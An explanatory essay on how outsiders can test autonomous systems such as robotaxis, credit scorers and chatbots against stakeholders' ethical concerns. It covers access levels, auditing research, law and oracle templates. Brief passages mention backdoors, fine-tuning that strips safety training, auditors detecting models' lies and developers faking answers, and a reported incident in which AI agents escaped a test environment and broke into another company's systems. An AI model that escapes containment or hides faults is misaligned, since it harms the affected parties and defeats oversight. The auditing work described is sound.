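# Testing Other People's Autonomous Systems from the Outside, Against Stakeholders' Concerns

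## What an outside tester works with

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis, firefighting drones, the software that distributes electricity on a grid, credit-scoring programs and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build these systems test them, but often keep the software and the test results private.

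Outside testing is an attempt to check an autonomous system without relying on its builder. The tester did not build the system, does not control it, and cannot read its code or design documents, so they have to judge it by what it does. They also use a different standard from the builder's, which is whether the system behaves as the people it affects think it should.

In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues at King's College London (2023) proposed a tool that would let people test other parties' systems against their own concerns, especially people with little power to scrutinise how those systems are designed. The concerns they list are unfair credit ratings for mortgages, an offensive chatbot, and a care robot that violates a patient's privacy. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, add the power grid, where allocation policies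 often favour richer areas at peak demand and leave marginalised groups more exposed to outages. A household harmed by such a policy has a specific complaint but usually cannot inspect the software.

### The ambulance case

The running example from King's is a self-driving car in city traffic. It receives radio messages giving the position and movement of other vehicles, including ambulances and fire engines on a call. One such message comes from an ambulance approaching from behind. On an empty road, the car can pull over without affecting anyone else. In a queue at a red light, it may be able to make room only by crossing the stop line, scraping the van beside it, or mounting a kerb where people are standing. Any of these may help the patient in the ambulance, but each may harm someone else.

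A stakeholder might be a woman with a heart condition who has called an ambulance several times this year. She wants to know how these cars will act when she is the patient, but the maker will not show her the software.

She could look up the law. Under Rule 219 of Britain's Highway Code, which the government bulletin *Emergency and incident support vehicles* reprints, drivers should let the ambulance pass while complying with all traffic signs, and should avoid mounting the kerb. *Be Blue Light Aware*, from the English ambulance trust SECAmb, advises drivers not to make way if they would have to break the law to do so. So even the ambulance service's advice is against running a red light. The woman may disagree, and although the law is a guide to what the car should do, it doesn't establish what the car will do.

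Cars of this kind already get in the way of ambulances. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Waymo and the ambulance service both confirmed this, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), and the service reported no significant effect on patient care. In July the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), complained of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes incidents in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. In its letter to developers, NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A tester can therefore treat the ambulance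 as a routine test case rather than a thought experiment.

### Percepts, actions and traces

To test the car from outside, the woman needs a way to describe it that does not depend on what is inside. Akintunde and colleagues use the perception-action model from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In this model, the set *Prc* contains the percepts, meaning everything the system can take in, and the set *Act* contains the actions, meaning everything it can do. The tester supplies a percept, the system returns an action, and the exchange repeats. The record of the whole run is called a trace.

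In a short trace from the ambulance case, the tester might supply a red light, a van alongside and an ambulance 150 metres behind, and the car stays put. The tester then moves the ambulance to 50 metres behind, and the car creeps forward. When the tester puts the ambulance directly behind, the car stops at the line. The tester can't tell from this record how the car works, because a neural network, a list of hand-written rules or a remote operator could all have produced it.

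Some other terms come from software testing:

- The car is the *system under test*. For the woman it is also a *third-party system*, since someone else built it and controls it.
- A *scenario* is a full specification of the situation for one run: the road layout, the state of the light, the position of the van and of anyone on the pavement, the speed of the ambulance. Autonomous systems usually have some randomness in them, so a second run from the same starting point can give a different trace.
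- An *oracle* is the rule or judge that decides whether a trace passes or fails. For a pocket calculator the oracle is arithmetic. For the car it is much harder to say what it should be.
- A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, operates, regulates or is affected by the system. Here that covers the patient and the ambulance crew, the passenger in the car, the owner of the van, the people on the pavement and the road authority.

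The tester has black-box access, which means she can only supply inputs and observe outputs. This is still much more than a bystander has. In Austin, a man filmed the robotaxi as it stood in the ambulance's way. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the car inches forward in the film but does not clear the road. Waymo told the broadcaster that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way. Both accounts could be true, because a U-turn in a tight street begins with the car inching forward. The film records only part of the trace, the car's actions without its percepts, so no one outside the company can tell from it when the car first registered the ambulance, or whether it did. In a test, the tester chooses the percepts, so she at least knows what she put in and when.

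### The test loop

Akintunde and colleagues arrange the work as a loop that starts from an ethical model, a formal statement of what a stakeholder counts as better or worse behaviour. A first version can come from laws and published guidelines, or from a learning algorithm that generalises from examples the stakeholder has judged. The paper provides templates for turning the model into a numerical pass mark. Suppose the woman begins with a single rule, that the car must always make way for an ambulance.

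A test generator uses this model and the car to search for scenarios worth running. It looks for situations where the car could clearly break the rule, and for situations where principles conflict and the car has to give up one to keep another. The tester runs the scenarios on the car or a simulation of it and collects the traces. A conformance analyser then applies the oracle to each trace and returns a pass or a fail. For example, if the car stays where it is because the only free space is a pavement with a child on it, it fails, because the rule was to make way.

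Next, the woman reviews a selection of the results. She sees the child and disagrees with the verdict, because she would not want the car to mount that pavement for her either. Her objection is a counterexample to the ethical model, not a criticism of the car. A learning module uses it to add an exception to the model for people on foot, and the generator starts again from the new version.

The selection has to include both passes and failures, as Akintunde and colleagues specify. If the woman saw only the failures, she could tell if the model was too strict but not if it was too lenient. For example, if a car blocked her ambulance to avoid scratching its paint and the model allowed this, the case would count as a pass and she would not see it.

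The loop stops when no one can find another counterexample, which means the woman agrees with the verdicts. The car may still be failing half of its tests at that point. Unlike a programmer who debugs a program until it passes a fixed test, the tester repairs the test and leaves the program unchanged. The woman ends up with an oracle she endorses and a list of traces that fail it. Akintunde and colleagues are looking for these failures, which are deviations from what she considers ethically significant.

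There are two reasons to be careful with this stopping rule. First, she may agree with the model on the scenarios she has seen but not on others. If the generator keeps producing easy cases, she will soon run out of objections, and the loop will finish early with a poor model. Second, her views have to stay the same while the model is being fitted to them. Parashar and colleagues, whose method also learns a stakeholder's preferences from comparisons, assume that the user reports her preferences truthfully and that the criterion behind them does not change. The King's loop seems to need a similar assumption if it is ever to end. Yet the loop is also meant to help stakeholders understand their own concerns better, which often leads people to change them.

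Each stakeholder can run the loop separately and arrive at a different model. A cyclist who has had cars swerve at him will not end up with the same model as the heart patient. Akintunde and colleagues leave such disagreements to the stakeholders, and suggest that they use their test cases to discuss and negotiate with each other. This seems sensible, because stakeholders can argue much more concretely about a scenario where the patient says the system fails and the cyclist says it passes than about "safety".

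### Four difficulties

Akintunde and colleagues name four obstacles. Mousavi, one of the six authors, lists the same four in a talk, *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (2023).

There are far too many scenarios to test them all. If the ambulance case is described by ten features, each with five possible settings, there are nearly ten million combinations. At ten seconds of simulation each, one computer would need about three years to run them once. The tester has to pick the few that are likely to expose a fault or give real grounds for trust. To steer that search and to compare search methods, she needs a measure of how effective a scenario is, and defining that measure is a separate problem.

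The same trace can also pass under one ethical framework and fail under another. A person who thinks in duties asks whether the car broke a rule, a consequentialist adds up the harm to everybody on the road, and a virtue ethicist compares the car with an exemplary driver. Akintunde and colleagues give a template for each framework rather than choosing between them.

A tester who has chosen an ethical framework still lacks an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a system's behaviour is correct for a given input. Someone who accepts that duties are what count must still say how the duty to let an ambulance through compares with the duty not to damage a van, precisely enough for a program to apply. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes this difficulty for software in general. Without an automated oracle, a human has to judge each result, which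 severely limits the number of tests. Most software at least has a right answer to look for, but for the car there may be no answer that everybody accepts. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of universal moral principles as an obstacle to testing how cars act when a collision is unavoidable.

The last difficulty is finding suitable stakeholders. They need to differ in background, demographics, and their relation to the system and to one another. A panel of frequent robotaxi passengers, however varied in age and income, leaves out the person in the ambulance. Stakeholders must also be able to understand the material. A heart patient can judge a replay of a junction but can't do much with a table of percept sequences. This difficulty looks harder to solve than the other three because better algorithms do little to help. It also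 matters most to the scheme's purpose, since the people with the least power over a system's design are often the hardest to recruit.

Akintunde and colleagues call their work an initial proposal and report no experiment. They planned to fill in the algorithms for autonomous vehicles and were building a simulator to run the scenarios and show them to stakeholders. Parashar and colleagues, a separate group at MIT and the defence company Saab, have since run black-box ethical tests on simulated power grids and fire-rescue drones. They used a language model in place of stakeholders, so their experiments don't show whether real people would come to agree with the verdicts.

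### What the developer has

A developer who tests the same car starts with two things that the outsider lacks, the specification and the internals.

The developer can use the specification as an oracle. If it requires the car never to cross a stop line on red, a car that stays at the line with an ambulance behind it has done what its designers intended and passes the test. The heart patient may fail the car on the same trace, even though she and the developer agree about what it did and there is no bug to find. This is the main reason a developer's own testing, however thorough, cannot replace hers. The developer tests the car against the developer's intentions, which may be exactly what she objects to.

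Access to a system's internals helps explain why it failed. When a car blocks an ambulance, its developer can check the logs to see whether the radio message arrived, whether the software recognised it, and which options the planner compared. The developer can then change something and run the scenario again. This advantage is somewhat smaller with neural networks, because their behaviour comes from training and can't be read from the source code, but the logs and the ability to retrain still help a lot. An outside tester sees only that the ambulance did not get through, and may be unable to tell whether the car failed to notice it or noticed it and gave it a low priority.

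Varying the scenario can help her tell whether the car weighed the ambulance against other things or failed to detect it. If she removes the van, widens the road and turns the light green, the car can make way without any downside. A car that was weighing the ambulance against other things should then move over. If it still doesn't move, it probably hasn't detected the ambulance.

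## Getting access to someone else's system

The woman needs a car she can test, or at least a working copy of the software that drives it, before she can move the van or turn the light green. The maker won't show her the software, so she has to get access another way. Each way lets her change only some things, and that determines which of her questions she can answer.

### What each level of access shows

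Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four kinds. With black-box access, testers can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer. With white-box access, they can see the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

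Suppose a lender's program refuses two applicants because it estimates their risks of default at 51% and 95%. A tester who sees only the decisions can't tell the two refusals apart. With the percentages, she can see that a slightly higher income might have changed the first decision, and she needs far fewer queries to find the cutoff. Companies have a reason to withhold these numbers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator can use a language model's probabilities to work out its size and architecture.

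Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access may include this text, which can help an evaluator tell a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it. But Casper and colleagues warn that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. A tester can use the reasoning text to decide what to try next, but shouldn't take it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

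The woman can only test indirectly whether a car that blocked the ambulance had detected it, and access to the car's internals could help. A tester with the car's activations can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether an ambulance is present. If no probe succeeds, the car probably never detected the ambulance. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about chatbots that pander to their users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from a chatbot's internals whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. They add that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

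Documents can reveal choices that would take very long to infer from behaviour. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe how, around 2017, Facebook's News Feed algorithm put five times more weight on emoji reactions than on likes. This amplified emotional posts, and the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider with the ranking formula could have asked about that weight at the start. However, documents can't establish how the finished system behaves, because the same data or training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else.

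The names of these levels are not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means having the logs, prompts and record of an agent's tool calls, but none of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues use the same word for a partial view of the internals. A company that runs someone else's model may have plenty of logs but no view of the internals, so a test report should list exactly what the testers had.

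### The practical routes

The most direct way to get access is to buy the product. A family worried about a care robot can put one in a flat and vary the furniture, the people and the instructions. They can film what it does, though they won't know what its sensors registered. They have to pay for the robot and anything it breaks, and they can't run tests faster than real time. Buying doesn't work for Waymo's robotaxis, because the company sells rides rather than cars. A passenger can choose the route and the hour, but can't arrange for an ambulance to come up behind the car.

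Products like these often update themselves over the internet. If a robot passes a test in March and fails it in May, the family may have tested two different programs. They should note the version number, if the maker publishes one, and rerun the same few scenarios at the start and end of each session. If the results change, the robot may have been updated, and earlier results may not apply to the new version.

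Querying a public interface is much cheaper per run. Many AI companies let programmers send requests to a model over the internet and pay for each one. A short request costs very little, although a long task for an AI agent can cost far more. The tester can vary every word of the input and keep an exact record of the exchange.

Usage limits make rare failures hard to find. If a chatbot gives an offensive answer in one of every hundred conversations, a tester needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. With a limit of 50 a day, that takes six days, and the company may change the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues say rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model after the company replaces it, since otherwise nobody else can repeat the test.

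Another of their objections to testing only the public version is that its safeguards can hide what the model is capable of. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know if a model could help build a weapon. It matters much less to someone worried that a chatbot will offend users, because those users get it with the safeguards on.

On a platform that treats each user differently, a tester can open several accounts and pose as different people, which Cen and Alur call a "sock puppet audit". The tester varies details such as age, address or browsing history and records what the platform shows each account. This costs little money, but each account needs a believable history, and some sites ask for a phone number or identity document. The method is of limited use for credit scoring, because lenders check applicants against real records and lying on a loan application can be fraud.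 Accounts also change with use, so a second run doesn't test quite the same "person". Running the accounts at the same time limits the damage from unannounced software updates, because an update is then likely to affect all of them.

For the ambulance case, the best route would be to run the maker's software in a simulator. The woman could put a simulated child on the pavement without endangering anyone, record the whole trace, and freeze the software version so that others could repeat the test. However, the maker would have to give her a working copy, though she wouldn't need to be able to read its code. She would also need a simulator that produces sensor data in a format the software accepts.

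The simulator may also misrepresent the world. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre that advises the Pentagon, describes a catch-22. To check that a simulation is good enough, testers must know which features of the world affect the system's decisions, but with a black box, this is what they are trying to find out. Some programmes respond by copying a real location in great detail with laser scans, but this takes a lot of work, and the simulation may run slower than real time. Using recorded sensor data takes less work, but the data doesn't change in response to what the system does. For example, a drone that is unsure about an object might fly round it for a better look, but the recording contains only the original view.

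A tester can also ask the company for access and sign a contract. This can let the tester examine the system's internals and documents, and the company can keep the version unchanged during the test. The main drawbacks are limited time and reduced independence. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

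The terms of access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

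Finally, the law can compel a company to give an auditor or regulator access. The statute then determines what the tester can vary and record, and she may have to wait for an authority to approve her request. Most stakeholders can't get access this way themselves.

### Is black-box access enough?

Without the company's cooperation, nearly all of these routes give only black-box access. Casper and colleagues think this is not enough for a rigorous audit.

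Their first reason is that testers can't try every input and have to guess which ones matter, so they miss rare failures and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Testing can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that there are none. Testers' choice of inputs can also mislead them, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

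The second reason is that an outsider can't examine the parts of a black box separately. If a chatbot turns down a request, the outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. This limitation also makes explanations of the system's behavior unreliable and gives the developer little help with repairs.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box tools are better at finding faults. With access to the weights, a tester can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards failure, while a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models by developing them on an open model first. White-box testers can also train a model a little further to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. In some experiments, further training on a small number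 of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

The heart patient isn't going to repair the car, so it doesn't matter to her that black-box tests are poor guides to repair. But it does matter that they can miss failures. The car could handle an ambulance correctly in fifty runs and still fail at a junction she never thought of.

Cen and Alur instead ask what minimum access every auditor should get. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model shows how a particular system behaves, since the other three are compatible with many different models. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the finished model. They compare testing with this access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

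They see several other advantages in it. The company reveals less about its trade secrets, so it has less reason to object. An auditor can test situations that have not happened yet, and can do so before release. The same tests also work on any model with the same kinds of input and output. The woman could run the same ambulance scenarios on two makers' cars and compare them, even if their software had nothing in common, and she could run them again after either maker rebuilt its system.

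The results of a black-box audit are sure to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the same system the public gets. The two can differ if the system is updated or if its owner answers testers differently from customers. Cen and Alur therefore overstate their case when they write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

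The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access sometimes isn't enough, and that it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful. Both groups want auditors to have some information about how developers build their systems, and both take leaks seriously.

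Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work at scale can't be tailored to every system. But Casper and colleagues want more scrutiny wherever the stakes are high, and think companies can allow it safely. For example, an auditor could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They add that auditors may be a smaller leak risk than the company's own staff, whom rivals regularly try to recruit.

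Later work mostly ties the level of access to the purpose of the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to define it. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while full access to the internals suits a model far more capable than the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice developers still decide how much access to give, and usually grant only black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that companies have become more secretive as competition has grown, which makes black-box methods more attractive. It also observes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests, so insiders don't have a complete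 view either.

Goyal and colleagues, including Cen from the 2024 paper, measured how much extra access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how far into the target model it could see.

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. A gap of 1 means the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Across 1,650 small models, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor network was reasonably large. Seeing the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

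The results were very different when the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better when it could see the raw score behind the prediction, and better still when it had access to the model's internals.

The last task was to spot lies told by four large language models, scored so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the auditors averaged 0.90. With access to a single internal layer, they averaged 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. But these auditors had trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. On new kinds, even the auditors with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average. For some kinds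 of lie, more access made them worse.

The models in the first two tasks were tiny and ran on synthetic data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a robotaxi, but the reason behind the fairness result probably will. Whether a car makes way is also a fact about its outputs, so the woman would likely learn more from another thousand runs than from inspecting the weights. The same is true for an applicant who suspects a lender of discrimination. But someone who suspects the company of faking the answers needs deeper access to the system.

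### When the customer can't see inside either

The US military pays for the systems it tests, but it still has trouble getting access to them. Porter and colleagues found that the programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. The programmes also refused to let testers attach recording instruments, to protect their algorithms. This left the government's testers with a black box, although the developer could see how the system worked.

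Porter and colleagues object because testers can try only a few of the situations a system will meet and have to predict the rest. They describe a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road usually comes with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may learn to rely on the rise, so that it appears to detect road edges perfectly but drives off a cliff, where there is no rise. A tester who knew the car relied on the rise could predict this without testing it at a cliff. Without that knowledge, they argue, the military has to either test everything, which is impossible, or accept an unknown amount of risk.

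As a remedy, they propose that the Department of Defense obtain rights to the decision software and the data it produces. They admit that this goes against the developers' interests and that the department has historically failed to get such rights. An outsider with no contract is unlikely to do better by asking.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that some components will stay opaque. For example, a vision component might stop a vehicle whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. Much of the guidebook's advice is about what to require before buying a system. The system should consist of modules with interfaces that the government owns, so that testers can record each module's inputs and outputs even when they can't see how the module works. It should also have built-in connections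 for instruments that record how the system reaches its decisions.

For components that remain opaque, the guidebook recommends testing throughout the system's life, including after delivery, and using automated searches to find unusual results and the boundaries where behaviour changes. It also recommends "runtime assurance", in which a simpler, predictable program monitors the autonomous one and takes over if it does something unsafe. The Department of Defense warns that when a system keeps learning in use, test results describe it only as it was when tested.

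An outside tester can copy the repeated testing and the boundary searches, but getting the interfaces and instruments takes buying power or similar leverage. A city or road authority that licenses robotaxis could require a test connection as a condition of the licence, which would help the heart patient more than any technique she could use alone.

### Testing without an invitation

The first obstacle for a tester without permission is usually the terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. These terms often forbid false identities, automated queries or attempts to get around safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Losing access may end the test even if the company never goes to court.

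Breach of contract is not normally a crime, but breaking a system's terms of use may be one under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fictitious accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms would not in itself be a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

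Under a 2022 policy, the US Justice Department declines to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy covers the search for security flaws, so testing whether a credit scorer is unfair doesn't obviously qualify. Even without a prosecution, the company could still sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence in itself, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest.

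Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators can approve researchers to receive internal data for studies of "systemic risks" such as harm to public health or elections. These researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. A separate provision gives researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, without requiring the same approval.

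This helps someone who studies what a social network recommends to teenagers. But it is mainly a right to data the platform already holds, and a tester usually wants to run new scenarios. It also doesn't help the patient, the household with power cuts or the mortgage applicant, because cars, grids and credit scorers are not online platforms.

Researchers have therefore asked for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who test in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed a version for AI models in 2024, in which companies would commit not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts for the testing. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more day to day, since a company can easily suspend an account without going to court. However, a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, and it can't cover harm to other people.

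That last limit matters most in the ambulance case. The woman can ride in a robotaxi and film what it does without much legal risk. But she most wants to vary the radio message that announces an ambulance, and broadcasting a false one on a public road would endanger people and probably break several laws. To run that test she needs a simulator or a closed track, and for either she needs the maker's help, given voluntarily or required by an authority.

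## Turning stakeholders' concerns into a test verdict

Suppose the maker relents and lets the woman run its software in a simulator. After an afternoon she has a few hundred traces of the car meeting an ambulance, and she needs a pass or a fail for each. Someone first has to find out what concerns people have, and then turn each one, such as her concern that the car should let the ambulance through, into a rule exact enough to compute.

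### Where concerns come from

Laws and official guidelines are the easiest source to use because they are already written down. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that testers extract rules or numerical values from texts such as the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. The Highway Code has rules that a program can check, such as stopping behind the stop line. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for bringing ethical concerns into the design of a system, so it can help a tester organise the work, but it doesn't specify what a car should do about an ambulance. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that general principles are usually very abstract, and that a programmer can implement only one narrow reading of them.

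Official texts can also leave people out. Charisi and colleagues name three groups who need to know that a machine behaves ethically: its designers, its users and the regulators. The heart patient doesn't build the car, ride in it or license it, so she belongs to none of these groups. The tester has to ask her what she wants.

Interviews and workshops are the obvious ways to ask stakeholders about their concerns. It probably helps to show people concrete behaviour, because almost everyone agrees with "the car should be safe". In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary users look for harmful results in an image search engine, and found it invaluable for users to make sense of the results together. A workshop may therefore turn up concerns that separate interviews would miss.

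Users sometimes find problems without being asked to look. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collects 15 cases in which users detected or investigated harmful behaviour while using a platform, and closely examines four, which involve programs that crop images or rate things. These cases show a tester what already bothers people, but they come only from users who noticed a problem. An applicant whom a credit-scoring program wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

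### An audit led by users

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool that helps ordinary people turn a vague concern into a list of specific failures. They tested Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Newspapers use it to flag or reject readers' comments.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable, where ratings are most informative about where the user draws the line. In about 30 seconds, the tool fits a model that predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments. The user then picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective's ratings differ from the predicted ones. The user selects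 some of these examples and writes a report explaining what is wrong with them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found the same kinds of problem that experts had found in earlier audits, as well as some that had received little attention. Lam and colleagues report that Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

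In terms of the King's loop, the 20 ratings are a stakeholder's examples, the fitted model is her ethical model, and a large gap between her predicted rating and Perspective's is a failed test. She gets a test oracle without having to define toxicity. Seventeen people are enough to show that this can work, but too few to show how often it would.

The shortcut depends partly on data that an outside tester may not have. Twenty ratings are enough because the tool also uses Perspective's training data, which contains many other people's ratings of the comments. It fills in one person's missing ratings from those of people with similar views. According to Stanford HAI, a third party could host such audits without the company's help, but would first need to obtain a suitable dataset. Nobody has a comparable set of verdicts on cars and ambulances, so the heart patient would probably have to judge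 many more than 20 scenes.

AI assistants can reduce the work, at some risk to the result. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI help. One assistant suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of people's attempts to make the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the assistants' assessments and draft reports with little change, which is a serious drawback in a test meant to express a stakeholder's own concerns. It seems safer to let an assistant suggest scenarios and have the stakeholder give her verdict before she sees the assistant's.

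### Three templates for an oracle

Once a tester knows what stakeholders want, she can express it using one of Akintunde and colleagues' three templates, which cover duties, consequences and virtue.

In the duty-based (deontological) template, the tester gives every action a value, using a function called *Obj*. The simplest scale has three values, Forbidden, Neutral and Obligatory, each one step from the next. She then supplies a sequence of percepts, α, and takes the last action the system performs in response, *a*. The system passes if

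*Obj*(ideal after α) − *Obj*(*a* after α) ≤ ε

Here "ideal" is the best action after those percepts, and the tolerance ε is the largest gap the stakeholder will accept. On the three-step scale, a car that does something neutral when it had an obligation is one step short of ideal, so it fails if ε is 0 and passes if ε is 1.

This oracle evaluates only the last action, so it can miss earlier bad ones. For example, if a car blocks the ambulance for 40 seconds and then pulls over, its last action is good. The tester can catch the delay by applying the oracle after each new percept instead of once at the end.

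The consequentialist template takes in the whole course of action, β, and the environment, *env*:

*Obj*(ideal after α, *env*) − *Obj*(β after α, *env*) ≤ ε

The ideal is now a sequence of actions, and *Obj* is a weighted sum of the effects on everyone in the scene: the patient, the passenger, the van's owner and the people on the pavement. Which action is right depends on the environment. Suppose the woman counts every ten seconds of delay to the ambulance as −0.2 and a scrape on the van as −0.5. If the light will stay red for another 40 seconds, waiting for green scores −0.8 and scraping past the van at once scores −0.5, so a car that waits is 0.3 short of the ideal. If the light will change in ten seconds, waiting scores only −0.2, so a car that scrapes the van is 0.3 short.

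The tester knows when the simulated light will change, but the car doesn't. The template leaves open whether the ideal may depend on facts that the car couldn't have known. It would be fairer to compare the car's choice with the one that does best on average over the waits the car could reasonably expect.

The template for virtue ethics has no table of values for duties or effects. It compares the system with an exemplary agent, which Akintunde and colleagues call a "robotic saint". For a car, this might be an idealised driver learned from driving logs, with accidents as examples of what to avoid. The exemplar is a set *S* of behaviours, each of which pairs a sequence of percepts with a sequence of actions. The tester runs the system on many inputs and collects its behaviours in a set *B*. The system passes if both of these hold:

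- for every behaviour in *B*, there is one in *S* at most ε away from it
- for every behaviour in *S*, there is one in *B* at most ε away from it

(The formula printed in the paper ranges over *B* twice, but the text makes clear that the comparison should run both ways.)

A car that mounts the pavement at speed fails the first condition, because no exemplary driver does anything like it. A car fails the second condition if it never does something that exemplary drivers do. Suppose exemplary drivers at a red light sometimes wait for the ambulance to find a way round, and sometimes edge forward into a clear space. A car that always waits meets the first condition but fails the second, because nothing it does resembles edging forward. Failing it is too harsh if waiting is just as good as edging forward. The tester also has to run the car in every kind of situation that *S* covers, or the car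 will fail only because she didn't test it enough.

Akintunde and colleagues also propose a version that measures convergence, meaning how much closer the system's behaviour gets to the exemplar's as the traces get longer. This would suit a car that drives clumsily at first but soon drives like the exemplar. In either version, somebody has to choose the exemplar. Logs of ordinary drivers include bad driving, such as panicking at the sound of a siren.

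### Working the ambulance case

Akintunde and colleagues apply the duty-based oracle to their ambulance example. The car has duties to respect human lives, give way to ambulances, and avoid damaging other cars. They assign −2 to hitting a person, −1 to blocking the ambulance, and −0.5 to damaging a car, as a rough indication of how much each duty matters. We assume that an action that breaks no duty is worth 0.

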